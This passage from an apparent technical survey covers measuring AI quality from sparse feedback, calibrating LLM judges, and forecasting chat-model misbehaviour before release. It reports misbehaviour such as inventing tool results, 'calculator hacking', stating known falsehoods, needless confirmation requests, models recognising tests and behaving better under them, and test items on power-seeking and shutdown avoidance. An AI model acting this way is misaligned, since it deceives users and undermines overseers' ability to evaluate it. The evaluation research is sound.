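With 1.5 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, a κ of 2.5 gives an estimated quality of 62.5%. The prior for κ therefore largely determines the estimate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* centres its prior for κ on 2.5, with a 95% range from about 0.8 to 8, and its prior for r₊ on 7%, with a range from about 2.6% to 19%. For this customer, with a uniform prior on quality, these priors give an expected quality of about 60% and a 95% interval from 37% to 82%. The interval is this wide even if the rates of 4% and 6% are known exactly, so more feedback from this customer alone could not narrow it.

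The paper argues that such priors describe how people use the buttons, not how good the system is, and that an operator can therefore set them without labels. The operator reads the two feedback rates off a dashboard and assumes that half of the answers are good. With 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, this gives r₊ = 10% and κ = 2. Putting κ into the formula gives a quality of 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, the figure the operator assumed. According to the paper, the priors are wide enough to cover any true quality from 30% to 70%. If the true quality were 80%, however, κ would have to be 8, outside the prior's 95% range. Priors set this way are better for detecting a change since the dashboard reading than for measuring quality.

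### Testing the feedback model with simulated users

The paper tests its model on answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counting the 62.5% that scored 7 or more out of 10 as good. The researchers simulated users who gave feedback on these answers. Satisfied users gave feedback between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users did so up to ten times as often. The model groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, which corrects for some topics attracting more feedback than others.

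| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26% | not given |
| Weighted by topic, no difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Two response rates, the same in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Two response rates per topic, vague priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Two response rates per topic, informative priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

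Only the last interval contains the true figure. Weighting by topic removed some of the error, but dissatisfied users were still over-represented within each topic. When the researchers varied the maximum ratio of response rates from 1 to 30, the model with informative priors was off by 4 to 13 points, and the raw share by 2.5 to 43. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded at the same rate, the raw share was more accurate, because the priors corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

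The model that only weights by topic predicted held-out feedback almost as well as the model with informative priors, but its error in estimating quality was more than three times as large. Checking the models against held-out feedback would therefore not have shown which one to trust.

In 50 further simulations, the intervals from the informative priors contained the true quality every time. But the true quality was 62.5% in all 50, so a fixed interval of 40% to 80%, chosen in advance, would also have contained it every time. The prior for r₊ was centred on 7%, the average of the range from which the simulation drew its response rates. A real operator would not know that average. The clustering also discarded about half of the prompts because they did not fit any topic, so the estimates provide little information about a customer with unusual questions.

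The typical interval in these simulations was 40 points wide, even with about 1,700 pieces of feedback. If a person graded 23 answers chosen at random, the interval would be about as wide and would not depend on any belief about who clicks. The answers would have to be chosen at random, because using 23 answers that users complained about would bring back the same bias.

### Combining a model judge with human grades

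Human grades go further when a language model has also graded everything. *Calibeating*, a term from forecasting, means improving a set of predictions by calibrating them, and van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply it to this problem. The standard estimator starts from the judge and uses the human grades to correct it:

average judge score over all answers + average of (human grade − judge score) over the graded answers

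Suppose the judge passes 850 of a customer's 1,000 answers, or 85%. Staff then grade 50 of the answers, chosen at random. The judge passed 42 of these 50, or 84%. Staff accept 34 of those 42 and 1 of the 8 that the judge failed, which is 35 of the 50, or 70%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 14 percentage points too high, so the estimate for all 1,000 answers is 85% minus 14 points, or 71%. If the judge's scores are fixed before the grading, this estimator is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it less precise.

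Van der Laan and van der Laan first calibrate the judge on the graded answers and then average the calibrated scores. Here a pass becomes 34/42, or 81%, and a fail becomes 1/8, or 12.5%. Averaged over all 1,000 answers, this gives 70.7%. The three estimates are nearly the same, but their standard errors differ:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
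| 50 human grades alone | 70.0% | 6.5 points | 50 |
| With the judge's own scores | 71.0% | 5.7 points | 64 |
| With calibrated scores | 70.7% | 5.5 points | 70 |

A judge that passed 85% of answers at random would raise the standard error to 8.1 points if its uncalibrated scores went into the estimate. Calibration largely prevents this because it would give that judge's passes and fails almost the same score. The gain in the table is modest because the judge used there agrees only moderately well with the staff, and calibration can't add information that its scores lack.

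For judges that give numerical scores, van der Laan and van der Laan study two kinds of calibration. Linear calibration shifts and stretches the scores, much like the intercept and slope correction for hospital risk scores. Isotonic calibration allows any curve that never decreases. They prove that with large samples, no other non-decreasing curve gives a more precise estimate than the isotonic one, but they recommend linear calibration for small samples because it is more stable. Fitting the calibration to the same grades that enter the estimate can introduce a small bias, which they remove by calibrating each graded answer's score using only the other grades.

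Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined how many human grades a more flexible correction needs. The study used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones and an artificial judge with a bend in its scores that no straight line can fit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the uncorrected judge was off by 0.74 points per answer on average. A linear correction reduced this to 0.36 with 100 graded answers and did no better with 1,500. A small neural network reduced it to 0.34 with 100 and 0.32 with 1,500, but these results come from a single random split of the data. When Morandi repeated the linear fit on 50 splits, its error had a standard deviation of 0.023, so the difference between the two corrections at 100 grades could be due to chance.

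Morandi also describes a hierarchical version of the linear correction that pools across grading criteria, although the experiments used only one criterion. The same model could pool across customers. Suppose a judge's leniency varies between customers with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. In Morandi's data, ratings scattered around the corrected scores by about 0.48 points, so five human grades would estimate a new customer's offset with a standard error of about 0.21 points. The model would then give that estimate a weight of 66% and the average across customers the other 34%.

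Pooling can't fix a judge whose scores don't track human opinion. Morandi suggests alerting the operator when there is more than a 5% chance that the slope is below 0.3. The operator should then review the judge's instructions instead of correcting its scores.

### Eight to 64 labels on a new task

Several judges may be better than one, but the same few labels must then also be used to learn how to combine them. Seven judges who each answer A, B or tie can produce 2,187 patterns of answers. A table with a separate estimate for each pattern could capture any interaction between judges, but 64 labels would leave most of it empty. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler ways of combining judges, using four benchmarks and several label counts, most of them in the hundreds. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20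 comparisons, and clearly lower error in 11 of those.

They then treated each benchmark as a new task with only 8, 16, 32 or 64 human labels. The prior only selected a default method for each type of task, and the new labels determined every weight. When judges choose the better of two answers, the default weights each judge by the log-odds of its accuracy on the new labels. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and outvotes five judges that are right 60% of the time, whose weights add up to 2.0. When judges give numerical scores, the default is a linear regression that keeps the weights small.

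One alternative was to use whichever method did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on some of the labels and tests on the rest. A guarded version switches from the default only if the other method's estimated error plus one standard error is below the default's estimated error minus one standard error. For example, if the default's error is 0.24 and the other method's is 0.21, each with a standard error of 0.02, the guarded version keeps the default because 0.23 is not below 0.22. It would switch if the other method's error were 0.19.

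Zhu and colleagues give results for 16 and 64 labels, averaged over 12 random splits. The errors are mean squared errors on new examples.

| Benchmark | Labels | Default | Best in cross-validation | Guarded | Splits where the guard allowed a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 0.0340 | 0.0406 | 0.0340 | 0% |
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.0251 | 0.0323 | 0.0275 | 17% |
| LLMBar | 16 | 0.2600 | 0.2541 | 0.2560 | 58% |
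| LLMBar | 64 | 0.2053 | 0.2135 | 0.2051 | 8% |
| Arena100K | 16 | 0.2670 | 0.2671 | 0.2686 | 42% |
| Arena100K | 64 | 0.2399 | 0.2467 | 0.2427 | 25% |
| SummEval | 16 | 0.0664 | 0.0781 | 0.0664 | 0% |
| SummEval | 64 | 0.0513 | 0.0530 | 0.0518 | 17% |

Choosing freely was worse than the default in seven of the eight rows, though the difference was negligible in one. The guard prevented most of the harm, but never switching would have done at least as well in six rows. Switching brought a noticeable gain only on LLMBar with 16 labels. The defaults did well in the larger experiments on these benchmarks, so if Zhu and colleagues chose them with those results in mind, the test favours the defaults.

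With 16 labels, none of the methods was useful on LLMBar or Arena100K. Both benchmarks show every pair of answers in both orders, so A is the better answer exactly half the time. Forecasting 50% for every pair would give an error of 0.25, and all six errors with 16 labels are higher. Because both copies of a pair stay together, the 16 labels may come from only eight different pairs.

A prior that includes each judge's record on earlier tasks could probably do better than one that only selects a method. Suppose a judge was right 80% of the time on earlier tasks, and the variation in accuracy between tasks gives that record a prior strength of 20 labels. If the judge is right on 8 of the 16 new labels, the beta-binomial update puts its accuracy at 67%. The default method would start from 50% and give that judge no weight.

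## Forecasting how often a newly released chat model will misbehave

When a chat service replaces its model, most of the users and their questions stay the same, but nobody has seen the new model answer them. Serious misbehaviour is so rare that the developer may have to grade tens of thousands of replies after release to find a few cases, which users will already have received. To forecast the rate before release, the developer can start from the previous model's rate or have the new model answer questions that users asked the previous one.

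### Replaying old conversations with the new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach at OpenAI. Their method has five steps.

1. Sample. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate. Have the new model write the next reply.
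3. Audit. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Grade and freeze. Have a language model with fixed instructions check each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast. Record the forecast and stop changing the grader.
5. Compare. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies.

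The simulation holds the usage mix and the measurement fixed and changes only the system. But the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would have reacted to the new model.

The study covered four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The team excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold in those cases.

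Most of the rates were between 1 and 300 per 100,000 replies. At such low rates, a grader that wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 harmless replies distorts the results, adding 10 per 100,000 to every rate. The forecast can still match the later measurement because the same grader makes the same mistakes both times.

### How close the forecasts came

For GPT-5.4, the team replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2. The table shows the number of flagged replies per 100,000 for six of the 20 categories. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

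| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

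The forecast for invented tool results accurately anticipated a threefold increase that nobody could have predicted from the old rate. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error across all the releases, a factor of 1.5.

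Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale over 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the outcomes is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, so the correlation is little reason to run a simulation.

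The registered test compared the two sets of forecasts more directly, by their average log loss. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation is better). Log loss gives most weight to common behaviours, so the result depended almost entirely on three of them. The simulation did much worse on false statements and calculator hacking, and it did better on tool results by about as much as it did worse on false statements. The differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out.

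### When rates change

A forecast that repeats the old rate is hard to beat when the rate changes little, but developers care most about the cases where it changes. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

This comparison favours the simulation because it selects categories by their outcome. By definition, the old rate is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories these will be, but can see where the simulation predicts a large change. By the published figures, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the new model's actual rate than the old rate was in only four. A forecast of a large change was therefore a good reason to investigate,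 but it was no more likely than the old rate to be the closer estimate.

The simulation did better at predicting the direction of a change. Williams and colleagues compared it with the test that OpenAI normally publishes, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). All 13 cases involved disallowed content. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the prompts could not predict any change. In the remaining ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the prompts in seven. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

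The difficult prompts were also worse than the simulation at predicting the rates themselves. The simulation was closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). To convert scores on the difficult prompts into expected rates, the team used a separate regression for each category, fitted to only three earlier models.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, and their p-values are hard to interpret because both the forecasts and the baselines were revised. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. These did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from a more realistic simulation. These did better against both the old rates (p = 0.20) and the difficult prompts (p = 0.006).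 They then found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines, which changed the p-values to 0.66 and 0.047. They say that the 0.047 result should not count as confirmation.

### What caused the errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. If the simulated environment were perfect, the flagged rate there would match the real GPT-5.4 rate, so any gap measures the error from the environment. The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on the new and the old conversations measures the error from the change in traffic. The two multiply:

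forecast/actual = (old conversations/new conversations) × (new conversations/actual)

The first factor compares two simulated rates, and the second compares a simulated rate with the real one. If the change in traffic doubles the forecast and the environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which it has since fixed. Splitting the error between the environment and the change in traffic is less informative for behaviours that the simulation rarely produces. If the environment suppresses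 calculator hacking, the rate will be low on both old and new conversations, and comparing them won't show how much the change in traffic mattered.

A developer can also simulate the old model, then multiply its real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. This adjustment is meant to cancel the environment's errors. Across the nine categories with the necessary figures, the adjusted forecast was closer than the direct one in four, further off in four and the same in one. Hateful content was one of the categories where it was closer. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 and the old model's real rate was 17.8, so the adjusted forecast was 17.8 × 25.1/14.3, or 31. The actual rate was 39, and the direct forecast was 25.

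OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a related comparison between simulated GPT-5.6 Sol and simulated GPT-5.5, and forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It reports two significant changes, an increase of about 40% in disallowed sexual content and a decrease of about 40% in unsafe replies about mental health. But the threshold was a p-value of 0.1, at which one comparison in ten can be significant by chance, and there was no correction for testing several categories.

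The environment has apparently improved, because simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of only 1.2, although that figure excludes the error from changing traffic. OpenAI also changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies. The card for GPT-5.6 forecasts 8.6 but does not report a significant change between the two models, so most of the drop must come from changes in the method. Freezing the grader, as the fourth step requires, helps little if the developer replaces it before the outcomes arrive.

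### Variation within one release

Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in service. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation within a release was larger than the median change between consecutive releases, although the largest changes came from new releases. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during each release, so some of the weekly variation probably reflects changes to the system as well as to its users.

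Some of it is also due to chance. The study sampled about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, and the count could easily go from zero to three without any change in the underlying rate.

If the variation is real, the old model's latest rate is a better guide to next month than its average rate. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but concluded that recent ones might have been better. But there are fewer recent conversations, which makes rare behaviours harder to measure. At the forecast rate of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremist content, a sample of 200,000 would contain only two or three flagged replies.

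### When models can tell that they are being tested

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a forecast based on tests will be too low. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%. OpenAI has reported that test recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In another study, OpenAI trained its o3 model against hidden rule-breaking, and the rate in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that part of this drop might have occurred because the model got better at recognising tests.

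Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
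| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

Simulated conversations were far closer to real use. The model classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Conventional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

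In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues conversations written by another model, and the difference in style could reveal that it is being tested. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested about as often in simulated replies, which continued GPT-5.2's conversations (2.7 per 100,000), as in real ones (2.2 per 100,000). But these figures only count suspicions the model wrote down, and a model could act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

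Tools make a realistic simulation much harder. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read and change files, and the developer can't test an unreleased model on live systems because it might damage them. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model generate the result of each command. This second model could look up the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and past commands with their results, and it had read-only access to network services. They tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4 judge compared the real and simulated versions of a session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, which is about as often as guessing would produce. A stronger judge might still find differences that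 this one missed.

An unconvincing simulation doesn't always make a model more suspicious. In the discussion of the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter notes that models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, which also happens in real use. The commenter suggests that models mention tests less often in simulations without simulated tools because these surprises don't occur there.

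OpenAI has since used the method to compare newer agents. It reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment results for that model.

Researchers outside the company can make a weaker version of this forecast using public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still right about which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, which the grader needs to detect some kinds of deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the typical error for these categories from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be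 due to chance.

### Updating the forecast after release

Once the new model is in use, the developer can treat the forecast as a prior and update it with the first graded replies. The calculation below illustrates this and does not come from the study.

Rates in the published tables typically changed by a factor of two to two and a half from one release to the next. A beta prior with α = 2 has about this spread when the rate is low. Its strength is k = 2/m, where m is its mean. A prior centred on GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking, 11 per 100,000, therefore counts for 2/0.00011, or about 18,000 replies. A prior of the same shape centred on the simulation's forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 counts for about 118,000.

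Suppose the developer grades the first 20,000 replies. At GPT-5.4's real rate, about seven would contain calculator hacking. The table gives the updated rates per 100,000 for three possible counts. The last column combines the two priors, which start with equal weights and are then reweighted by how well each predicted the count.

| Flagged in 20,000 | Observed rate | Prior from old rate | Prior from simulation | Mixture of both |
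|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 35 | 23.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

After seven flagged replies in the first 20,000, the prior from the simulation still gives an estimate of 6.5, far below the real 35.2. A low forecast makes the prior strong, so a forecast that is much too low takes many replies to correct. Even after 100,000 replies with 35 flags, the estimate would be only 17, compared with 31 using the prior from the old rate. A mixture of the two priors adjusts faster. Seven or more flags in the first 20,000 replies had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 under the simulation's prior and about 5% under the old rate's prior, so the mixture gives the simulation's prior almost no weight. If there were no flags, the mixture would shift towards the simulation's prior.

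For common behaviours, the choice of prior soon stops mattering. The study graded about 700,000 conversations from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, far more than the number needed to outweigh either prior here. For extremist content, at 0.9 per 100,000, the old rate has as much weight as about 220,000 replies, so it would influence the estimate for much longer. The calculation also assumes that the new rate is constant, but the weekly figures give some reason to doubt this.

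### Forecasting behaviours too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million replies, but would happen about a hundred times in a billion real ones. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as it does for driverless cars, but doesn't show how close the system came to failing.

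Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query. A language model can give different replies to the same query, so each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If one query has a probability of 1 in a billion and another 1 in 1,000, both will probably look safe when the tester generates a single reply to each, but the second is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour.

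Most of the danger comes from the few queries most likely to make the model misbehave, and a larger deployment will include queries that are even more likely to do so. The method forecasts how the highest probability of misbehavior on any single query grows with the number of queries.

1. Draw a sample of m queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
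3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of queries in the sample with a score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. For a deployment with n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability.

The published solution has a minus sign in front of b, presumably a misprint, since the sign doesn't follow from the line in step 4. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises.

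The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, −log p will be 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

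The slope of a line fitted to ten points has a standard error of roughly 45% of its value. In this example, slopes within one standard error of the estimate give forecasts from 0.5% to 12%, even if the figure for 1,000 queries is exact.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the team checked how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all combinations of test and deployment size.

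Across all combinations, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so an error this large may not matter in practice. Underestimates are the more harmful mistake in a safety forecast, and the method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

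A harmful reply can be likely even when no single query is likely to produce one. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. The team calls this aggregate risk and forecasts it by drawing probabilities from the test sample and, for the extreme values, from the fitted line. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

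The team also tested its forecasts on misbehaviour that doesn't depend on a malicious user. It wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked one Claude model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what a model would do when it can act freely.

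All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries are drawn independently from the same distribution and differ only in number. The experiments met this condition because the team split one pool of generated queries into test and deployment sets. But real attackers watch which attempts fail and change their approach, so their later queries can be more effective than anything in the sample. Ordinary users may also start asking for new things once a model becomes more capable. Jones and colleagues leave such shifts to later work and suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release.

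OpenAI's replayed conversations would be a natural source of such queries, but estimating a probability near 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to each query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the model's probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. This works if the harmful answer is a known fact, but is much less suitable for calculator hacking or false claims about tools, which can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, they generated at least 100 replies per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword but a later one did, the method forecast this correctly 75% of the time.

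## When the quantity being estimated changes

A forecast for a new model stays useful only while the model behaves as it did when the developer measured it. This is the stable-parameter assumption. It is usually reasonable for a patient's drug clearance over two days, because clearance normally takes hours or days to change and doctors have at least a delayed marker of it. A language model on a company's server can change between two requests, without notice and for every customer at once, and an agent that keeps notes on its work may change a little with every task. Old observations then describe the system as it was before the change, and giving them full weight increases confidence in an outdated estimate.

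### Changes behind an unchanged name

Customers usually reach a language model through an API, under a model name the provider controls. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 189 API services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 probable changes on 29 of the services. Thirty-four of the changes affected models whose weights are public, so the provider had probably altered the software, hardware or numerical precision, or switched to another version.

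Services at one provider changed about twice a year, while those at several others changed less than once a year. A customer who grades ten tasks a day needs 50 days to collect 500 results. The chance that the service changes during that time is 13% at one change a year and 26% at 2.2 changes a year. Many of these changes may be too small to affect the failure rate.

Larger changes also happen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can also change a model's standing instructions without changing the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with modified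 instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

Some providers offer fixed versions, but these can change too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put the same moral questions to a fixed version in June and August. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary care. An average over all the components could have hidden the change. The paper concludes that researchers should record the date of every test and repeat a few standard questions, because the version name alone doesn't identify the system.

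### Conversations and memory

An unchanged model may have no single failure rate, because its replies depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Suppose a model fails in 2% of its first ten replies in a conversation and in 10% of later ones. If a customer's staff start holding longer conversations, the overall failure rate they see rises although the model is the same. This is a change in usage mix, and the customer can correct for it by estimating the two rates separately. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) looks for such effects by running the same prompts 20 to 30 times, either unchanged, slightly reworded, or with the model's previous answer fed back in.

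Because of memory, this dependence carries over from one task to the next. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes personal agents that save claims they have accepted from a user and reuse them in later chats, so one mistake can cause a series of failures.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies office assistants and coding agents whose memory accumulates during ordinary work. In one example, an assistant processed two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 and saved a summary giving the range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

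A rising failure count doesn't prove that memory is the cause. When the team ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, which was heading for collapse, violations accumulated both with and without memory. A cumulative count can only rise, but the emails were also becoming more sensitive. To separate the two causes, the team used a fixed set of test requests:

1. Let the agent process the first ℓ interactions and save a copy of its memory.
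2. Run the test requests with this copy, without letting the agent add to it.
3. Run the same requests without any memory.
4. Count a violation as caused by memory if it occurs only in the run with memory and its content can be traced to something stored there.
5. Repeat with a larger ℓ.

The share of requests with such violations rose with ℓ for the office assistants, which the team tested with eight kinds of memory, and for the coding agents. Shuffling the order of the interactions made little difference, so the cause was mainly what the memory contained. The size of the effect is less useful for a forecast, because many of the test requests had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The count also leaves out violations that memory prevented, so it doesn't measure the net effect on safety.

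Growth in memory is easier to forecast than a provider's hidden update, because an analyst can include the amount of stored memory as a predictor of failure and then forecast for next month's larger memory. But *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that operators also replace the model behind an agent's memory, delete the memory, or move it to another system. An agent with a new model and old notes is only partly a new system. Similarly, after each automatic update to a hospital risk score that keeps learning, like the one Levy and colleagues tested, earlier outcomes measure the error of a score no longer in use.

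### When people respond to the system

Users change their behaviour as they gain experience. For example, safety drivers pay less attention as a driverless car improves. Customers of a chat service may learn to avoid requests that fail, which lowers the recorded failure rate, or begin to trust the system with harder work, which raises it.

Acting on a forecast can also change the data, as in the example where early treatment halved infections among patients flagged by a hospital score. Discounting old data makes this worse because results from before the intervention lose weight sooner. If a company has staff correct likely errors before anyone records the result, it needs to record which answers they checked and grade a random sample of the system's uncorrected answers.

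### A jump from 2% to 10%

A simple calculation shows the damage. A system fails in 10 of its first 500 tasks, or 2%. Then the provider changes the model and the true rate rises to 10%. The next 50 tasks bring five failures, the expected number. An analyst who assumes a fixed rate now has 15 failures in 550 tasks and estimates

15/550 = 2.7%

with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 4.4%. The interval is narrow and excludes the true rate. It takes 300 tasks at the new rate for the estimate to reach 5%, and 3,500 for it to reach 9%. (The calculation leaves out the population prior, which hardly matters after 500 tasks.)

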